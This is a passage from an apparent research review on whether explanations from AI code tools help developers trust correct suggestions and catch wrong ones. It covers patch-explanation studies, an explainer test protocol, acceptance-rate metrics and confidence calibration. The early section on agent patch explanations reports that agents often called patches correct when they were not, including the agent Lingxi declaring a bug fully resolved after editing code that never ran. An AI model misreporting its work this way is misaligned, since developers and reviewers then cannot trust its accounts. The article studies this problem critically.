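| One place in the code | Predict the value that an expression should have | Predict the value it has after the patch, or that the patch changes nothing |

The model could also answer that the explanation didn't contain enough information, which separates vague explanations from misleading ones. According to Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the study, the questions covered 297 real bugs and five agents. Pan and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini to answer them because a stronger model might have worked out the answers without the explanation. On 40 questions, its answers agreed substantially with human researchers' answers (a kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

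| Agent | Bugs fixed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 73% | 0.597 |
| trae-agent | 82% | 0.558 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 0.435 |

OpenHands had the highest explanation score of the five agents, and trae-agent, which fixed the most bugs, came fourth. Pan and colleagues conclude that explaining patches and fixing bugs are distinct abilities. But the top four agents scored within 0.04 of one another, so their order is less certain than mini-SWE-agent's last place.

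Explanations were more accurate about the program as a whole than about particular places in it. OpenHands scored 0.723 on the intended behaviour of the whole program but 0.353 on the intended value of a particular expression. Explanations also often stated that a patch was correct when it wasn't. For example, the agent Lingxi changed a method that never ran when the researchers reproduced the bug, so the patch could not have fixed it. Its explanation still described the problem as fully resolved.

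Pan and colleagues built a second agent that runs additional tests and revises the explanation to fit the results. It improved the explanations of all five agents. The revised explanations are more accurate about the patch but not necessarily more faithful, because an accurate account of what a patch does can still leave out why the agent wrote it. Testing faithfulness would require changing the bug report or the surrounding files and running the agent again.

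### A test protocol

The first two steps test the explainer, so a team needs to do them only once for each combination of model and explainer. They require access to the model's weights or the ability to train a copy of the model. Someone who has neither can start at step 3.

1. Plant a shortcut in a copy of the model and confirm that the copy uses it. Discard the explainer if it ranks the planted tokens no higher than random ones.
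2. Randomise the weights. Discard the explainer if its explanations stay almost the same on functions with several plausible clues.
3. Run the model on an empty or neutral input. Discard any explanation that credits a particular line if the prediction and its score are about the same as for the full input.
4. Repeat the explanation on the unchanged input, then rename variables and reformat the code. Discard the explanation if repeats on the unchanged input highlight mostly different parts. If it changes only after renaming, check whether the model's score has changed too.
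5. Replace the highlighted part with plausible code, and do the same for 99 random parts of the same size and type. The highlighted part passes if its effect is larger than that of at least 95 of them.
6. Keep only the highlighted part, and compare it with the same 99 random parts. Discard the explanation if it fails both this step and step 5. If it fails only step 5, look for a redundant clue and report both.
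7. If the explanation is a reason written by the model, change the factor it names. Discard the reason if the output changes no more than after a control edit, even when all the other stated reasons are changed as well.

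## Whether explanations help developers trust the right suggestions

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help the developer. The developer may misread it, skip it, or take its presence as a sign that the suggestion is sound. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to record which suggestions developers accept and reject with and without explanations.

### Two rates instead of one

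Calibrated trust is reliance that is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. It can be measured by two rates: the share of correct suggestions that a developer accepts and the share of wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong:

| | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
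| No explanations | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 87 | 69 |
| Explanations that help | 63 of 70 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 75 | 81 |
| Explanations that only persuade | 66 of 70 (94%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 93 | 69 |

A right decision means accepting a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. The helpful explanations halve the number of wrong suggestions that developers accept and reduce the share of accepted code that is wrong from 28% to 16%.

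Overall agreement with the model would hide this gain. It falls from 87% to 75%, which could look as if the explanations made the developer less willing to use the model, and it is highest with the explanations that only persuade. The number of right decisions is a better measure, but it is 69 both without explanations and with the persuasive ones, even though the developer accepts three more wrong suggestions with the persuasive ones. A trust questionnaire could also miss the gain. The developer might rate their trust in the model 4 out of 5 in all three cases, or lower in the second because the explanations exposed more of its mistakes.

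*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as a signal-detection problem, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to accept it. For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser is

accuracy = p_H · p_AI + p_H · (1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) · p_AI · HR

where p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI working alone. The hit rate, HR, is how often people take correct advice when their own answer was wrong. The false-alarm rate, FAR, is how often they take wrong advice when their own answer was right.

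Suppose a reviewer judges 60% of functions correctly alone, a vulnerability detector judges 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. The reviewer switches to the detector's answer in 90% of the cases where only the detector is right (the hit rate) and in 80% of the cases where only the reviewer was right (the false-alarm rate). Their joint accuracy is then 0.42 + 0.036 + 0.252, or about 71%, which is hardly better than the 70% the reviewer would get by always following the detector. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 40% while keeping the same hit rate raises joint accuracy to 78%.

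When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the results, even if the person is no better at spotting its errors. Explanations that only persuade can therefore make the person and the AI together more accurate for a while, but do harm when the model is used on code it handles badly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside coding. The share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with a single overall recommendation to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. The conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, but not in how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

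### What developers say about explanations

Most studies of explanations for code models ask people for their opinions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* also tested whether people could judge the predictions correctly. Three engineers and researchers at Facebook looked at 30 predictions, each with up to five counterfactual edits, and judged whether each prediction was a true or a false positive. They were right about 26, and they rated 25 of the explanations useful, including nine very useful.

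The study had no control group, so we don't know how many predictions the participants would have judged correctly from the code alone. The study also doesn't report how many of the predictions were true positives. If 25 were, someone who believed every warning would have been right 25 times. Even if the 30 judgements had been independent, which they weren't, 26 correct out of 30 would give a Wilson interval of 70% to 95%.

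The participants' comments are more informative than the score. When a prediction was right, they said the explanation pointed to code that matched their suspicions, and one warned that this could be confirmation bias. The best clue that a prediction was wrong was an unreasonable explanation, such as an edit that called a method the class didn't have.

Reviewers relied on this clue most, but it could disappear as explanations improve. A search with a stronger language model would produce fewer absurd edits, and it might produce sensible-looking edits even for wrong predictions.

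Wang and colleagues asked 32 data scientists to rate a different kind of explanation in a 2022 version of the WheaCha study. For each Java method a model had named, they showed five training examples whose wheat (the code the model needed for its prediction) was most similar. As a baseline, they also showed five examples chosen by comparing entire methods. These are three of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

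| Statement | Chosen by wheat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| The system gives insight into how models work | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| I would feel comfortable using the model with this system | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The participants could not test whether the explanations were accurate. The researchers also told them beforehand that the technique finds the programs the model learned from, which may have influenced the ratings.

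Participants' scores were 4.5 for accuracy but 3.1 for comfort. In interviews, those who gave low comfort scores said that even an accurate explanation doesn't help much when the model seems to rely on almost random features of the text, and that they would still have to read the rest of the method themselves. Their low scores may be a sign that the explanations worked, because people who learn that a model relies on a stray variable name should feel less comfortable with it. Using comfort to measure success would count that discomfort against the explanation.

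The version of WheaCha published in 2023 tested whether explanations help users identify defective models, such as ones trained on mislabelled or biased data. Users did this far more accurately with WheaCha's explanations than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, SHAP or integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method. This is good evidence that explanations can help someone decide whether to adopt a model. It is weaker evidence that they help developers judge single suggestions, because sound models still make mistakes and many of a defective model's suggestions are right.

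### Agreeing with an explanation after seeing it

The survey in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* compared CodeQ's rationales with people's own reasons. The 37 participants (15 researchers and 22 students) looked at five Python completions and five Java tests. Before seeing the rationales, they marked the tokens they thought were responsible for selected outputs and judged whether each output was correct.

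The overlap (the share of distinct tokens that were on both lists) averaged 0.074 for completions and 0.306 for tests. For completions, the two lists had almost nothing in common. If a participant marks five tokens and the rationale has nine, a single shared token gives an overlap of 1/13, or about 0.077.

The paper concludes that the model reasons differently from human developers. That may be true, but the result could also occur if the rationales don't match what the model relied on, or if people mark only the most meaningful tokens and leave out brackets and line breaks. Like the comparisons with security experts, the overlap measures plausibility.

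The rationales shared hardly any tokens with participants' own explanations, but 53.6% of participants agreed with the rationales for completions when they saw them, and 62% agreed with those for tests. They may have learned something from the rationales, or they may have been willing to accept any list of tokens from a research tool. A third set of tokens, chosen at random, would have shown how often people agree with an explanation that has no basis.

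Of the 37 survey respondents, 89% agreed that CodeQ could help with fine-tuning a model and 84% that it could help in interpreting a model's output, but only 52% found the diagrams for code completion easy to read. The paper argues that such explanations can help people calibrate their trust, but respondents judged correctness before seeing the rationales, so the survey couldn't measure whether the rationales changed their judgements. Eight of the ten outputs were wrong, so a respondent could have scored 80% by rejecting everything.

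Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 practitioners about FeatureSHAP. Each rated six examples in which coloured highlights and percentages showed how much each part of the input had contributed to the output. The survey asked whether the highlights would help them accept, modify or reject the output. The study reports that practitioners found the scores meaningful and became more confident, but it did not record whether they accepted or rejected any outputs. It also measured "faithfulness" by asking whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important. People can't know that from reading the example, so their answers again measure plausibility.

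Vitale and colleagues describe a practical use for the scores. If a requirement in the prompt scores close to zero, either the model ignored it, which could mean a bug, or the model would have met it without being told. The developer can't tell which from the score, but can use it to decide which requirement to test first.

### Three levels of explanation in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, measured both trust and decisions. Their 34 participants reviewed nine real changes to a collection of Python algorithms, three under each of these conditions:

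- a recommendation to accept or reject the change
- the recommendation with a list of review comments, about 320 words long on average
- the recommendation and comments, plus highlighted code with detailed explanations that appeared when the participant hovered over it

| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
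| Decisions that matched the AI's | 68 of 102 (66.67%) | 91 of 102 (89.22%) | 79 of 102 (77.45%) |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Trust was highest with full explanations and agreement was highest with comments alone, so the choice of design would depend on which was measured. Both increases over a bare recommendation were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference in agreement between comments and full explanations was not significant (p = 0.06), nor were the differences in time.

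In this experiment, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the change, so agreement measures only how often people accepted correct advice. Participants overrode the advice 34 times when they saw only the recommendation, 11 times when it came with comments and 23 times when it came with full explanations. The comments clearly helped people accept good advice. But there was no wrong advice to catch, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the code would have scored 100%.

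Every disagreement with the AI went against the outcome that the study treats as correct, so the results can't support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that the lower agreement with full explanations may reflect more calibrated trust. They reason that detailed explanations give reviewers more to question. One participant accepted a change after noticing that the full explanation seemed to contradict its own recommendation to reject it. Such scrutiny would be valuable if the AI were wrong, but here it led to a decision that differed from the project's. The project's decision is an imperfect standard, though, because maintainers sometimes reject working code for reasons unrelated to its quality.

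The explanations weren't causal either. GPT-4o wrote the review and recommendation, then explained the feedback and highlighted the relevant code in response to a second prompt. The interface presented these highlights as the fragments that had most influenced the AI's decision, but the researchers didn't change the fragments to see whether the recommendation changed. They acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful. They considered SHAP and LIME but rejected them because both mainly suit smaller, accessible models and produce output that developers find hard to interpret.

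A programming error in the code that shuffled the tasks weakens the comparison further, because it made some combinations of change and condition more common than others. There were only nine changes, so a confusing one that appeared too often under one condition could account for part of the difference. The participants came from a recruitment website, only about half were professional developers, and none had a stake in the project.

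Participants mostly cited readability and correctness as reasons for their decisions. Only 3.4% of the reasons mentioned the AI, and none of these concerned a change shown with only a recommendation. Participants still often followed the AI, so their stated reasons don't reliably show how much it influenced them.

### When explanations make bad advice convincing

Outside coding, there is more evidence that explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, others in which reliance rose while trust stayed the same, and others in which people understood the AI better but relied on it no differently.

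Explanations from AI tools can make people's decisions worse, according to two news reports from 2026. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators review proposals for innovations. Tools that explained their recommendations could lead to worse decisions than tools that gave recommendations alone. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes an experiment in which primary care physicians and people without medical training judged medical images. Explanations did more harm than good in some situations, possibly because people find any explanation persuasive.

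A developer can often check a suggestion by running the code, but an evaluator in these tasks can't run a proposal to see whether it will succeed. Explanations may do less harm when a suggestion is easy to check than when it is hard to check, as with a security flaw that no test covers.

In an experiment with 136 people, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, found that imperfect explanations affected both people's reliance on an AI and how well they performed with it. This bears on whether faithfulness matters to developers, but the experiment wasn't about code.

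One way to limit persuasion is to adapt explanations to how much the reader trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people reasons supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forcing people to pause also reduced over-reliance.

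Similarly, when a developer has accepted ten suggestions in a row, a code review tool could show the strongest reason to doubt the eleventh. A counterfactual edit alone isn't enough for this, because it shows what would have changed the model's prediction, which may not be a reason to think the prediction is wrong.

### Showing confidence instead

An estimate of how likely a suggestion is to be correct may be more useful than an explanation to a developer deciding whether to accept it. Such estimates are calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so that, for example, about 80% of suggestions given a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

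Suppose a calibrated tool gives 50 of the 100 suggestions a confidence of 0.9 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.5. The first group contains 45 correct suggestions and the second 25, for a total of 70. The developer accepts all of the first group after a quick look, including the five wrong suggestions, and checks the second group carefully. If the developer keeps 24 of the 25 correct suggestions in the second group and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones, they accept 69 correct suggestions and 10 wrong ones overall. This is slightly better than the result with helpful explanations in the first table, and the developer had to check only half of the suggestions carefully.

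Confidence estimates have to separate correct suggestions from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. In this example, where 70% of suggestions are correct, a tool that gave every suggestion a confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help developers decide which ones to check.

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, found that the code models they tested were generally not well calibrated to begin with. Standard corrections such as Platt scaling improved the match. Platt scaling takes past suggestions whose correctness is known and fits a curve that converts the model's raw score into a probability:

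P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Here s is the raw score, and a and b are chosen to fit the past results. A team could fit the curve to its own test results, but it may stop fitting when the team changes its model or moves to an unfamiliar kind of project. Because the curve either always rises or always falls with s, Platt scaling can only keep the raw score's ranking of suggestions or reverse it entirely. It normally keeps the ranking, so a wrong suggestion that scored above a correct one stays above it.

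Tools can also show confidence for parts of a suggestion. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code completions with one of two kinds of highlighting or with none. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit helped participants work faster and make more targeted edits, and they preferred it.

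It makes sense that raw probabilities failed, because a token can be improbable for harmless reasons. A model that splits its probability between `total` and `result` as a variable name gives both a low probability, though either would work. Highlighting improbable tokens would also miss influential tokens that are probable, such as the comma in `rank`. Predicting which tokens people will edit comes closer to what a reviewer wants to know, though it would miss errors that programmers usually overlook.

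A confidence score helps a developer choose which suggestions to check, but it doesn't identify what might be wrong with them. A causal explanation can give the developer a place to start checking, such as the word "legacy" in the comment that led a model to call `md5`. A suggestion might have low confidence because the request was ambiguous, and the developer could fix that more easily by rewriting the request than by inspecting the code.

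Some displays show uncertainty without a number. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw several model outputs that might contradict one another. A coding tool could show that three out of five completions check the length of an input and two don't, which would also give the reviewer something specific to look at.

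### What reviewers of AI-written changes need

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and watched them do security-related coding tasks with an AI assistant. They found that developers now think about security mostly when they review code and less when they write it. No participant mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks in the interview.

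Participants also trusted routine boilerplate and security-critical code to a similar degree, and the tool gave no sign that one was riskier than the other. Participants' experience of working with or without AI did not reliably predict how well they handled security. With 15 people, the study can't estimate how common these patterns are, but it observed participants' behaviour as well as asking about it, and their answers didn't match what they did.

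Some developers had found their own ways to cope, such as restricting what agents were allowed to do, writing prompt templates that covered security, or asking the assistant after each task whether any security concerns remained. The assistant's answer is another model-written explanation, which the developer still has to check.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes what an explanation of an AI-written change should contain. In an invented example, some refunds in a payment service fail after a recent change, and an AI assistant writes a fix. Its explanation gives the reviewer:

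- the commit that introduced the fault
- the test that now protects the behaviour
- the project convention that the fix follows
- an assumption to confirm, which is that callers never legitimately leave out the payer's identifier

A reviewer can check each of these against the repository. They are evidence about whether the change is right, regardless of how the assistant arrived at it. A causal explanation concerns what led the model to write the fix. For example, if the model writes the same fix when the failing test is removed from the prompt, it may have guessed the cause from the error message alone.

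The evidence in Melo's list is usually more useful than a causal explanation for deciding whether to accept a single change. A test that failed before the change and passes after it is better evidence about the fix than a heat map of the prompt. Causal explanations become more useful when the same mistake keeps recurring. If an agent repeatedly calls an outdated function, removing one file at a time from its context might show that the calls come from an old example in the documentation, which the team can then delete.

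Melo also proposes measuring trust calibration time, the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about a suggestion. A shorter time isn't always better, since a developer could get one by approving every suggestion immediately, so the measure is most useful alongside the two acceptance rates. If an explanation leaves both rates unchanged but cuts the time from ten minutes to four, it has saved work without making the decisions worse. Melo presents these proposals as ideas to test.

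### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares faithful explanations with unfaithful ones while developers decide what to do with suggestions that are known to be right or wrong. Gao and colleagues propose part of such an experiment, in which each of their three levels of explanation would appear with both correct and flawed recommendations. It would show whether explanations help people catch errors, but not whether faithfulness matters. For that, researchers would need three groups of developers:

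| Group | What the developers see |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The suggestion alone |
| Faithful explanation | The suggestion, with an explanation that has passed tests like those in the protocol above |
| Unfaithful explanation | The suggestion, with an explanation that has failed those tests but looks just as reasonable |

The two kinds of explanation should have the same length and format, and people who take no other part in the experiment should rate them as equally plausible. Otherwise, the faithful explanations might do better only because they read better. Each developer should see only one kind, because someone who spots a few bad explanations may stop reading the rest. Every suggestion should appear in all three groups equally often, which would avoid the problem with Gao and colleagues' shuffling.

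The researchers should first establish whether each suggestion is correct, through thorough tests and careful review. Most suggestions should be correct, as in ordinary use, because developers who find errors in half of them will become unusually suspicious. For each suggestion, the researchers should record whether the developer accepts, edits or rejects it, how long the developer takes, and whether the final code works.

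If faithful explanations lower the acceptance of wrong suggestions and unfaithful ones don't, faithfulness affects developers' decisions. If both kinds raise the acceptance of good and bad suggestions alike, developers are responding to the presence of an explanation. If both kinds help equally, the benefit may come from making people slow down and look at the code, in which case a forced pause would be a simpler way to achieve it.

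A fairly small experiment could detect a big effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 80% to 60%, each group needs about 80 independent decisions about wrong suggestions. But decisions by the same developer are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2 and each developer sees ten wrong suggestions, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 220 from 22 developers. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 80 developers per group. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, each developer has to judge about 33 suggestions to see ten wrong ones, which would take roughly an hour and a half at the pace of Gao and colleagues' participants.

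The researchers should also vary the model's reasons for its suggestions, because a faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason for a correct answer. If a detector flags a vulnerable function because of a `/* legacy */` comment, it is right by luck, and a developer who sees that reason may dismiss the warning.

Suppose that 20 of the 70 correct suggestions and 24 of the 30 wrong ones are based on reasons that a developer would recognise as bad. A developer who rejects all 44 accepts 50 correct suggestions and 6 wrong ones. The developer then makes 74 right decisions, compared with 69 without explanations, and accepts 18 fewer wrong suggestions, but also rejects 13 more correct ones. This is probably worthwhile for code that handles passwords or payments, but it may not be for routine code that the team will test anyway.
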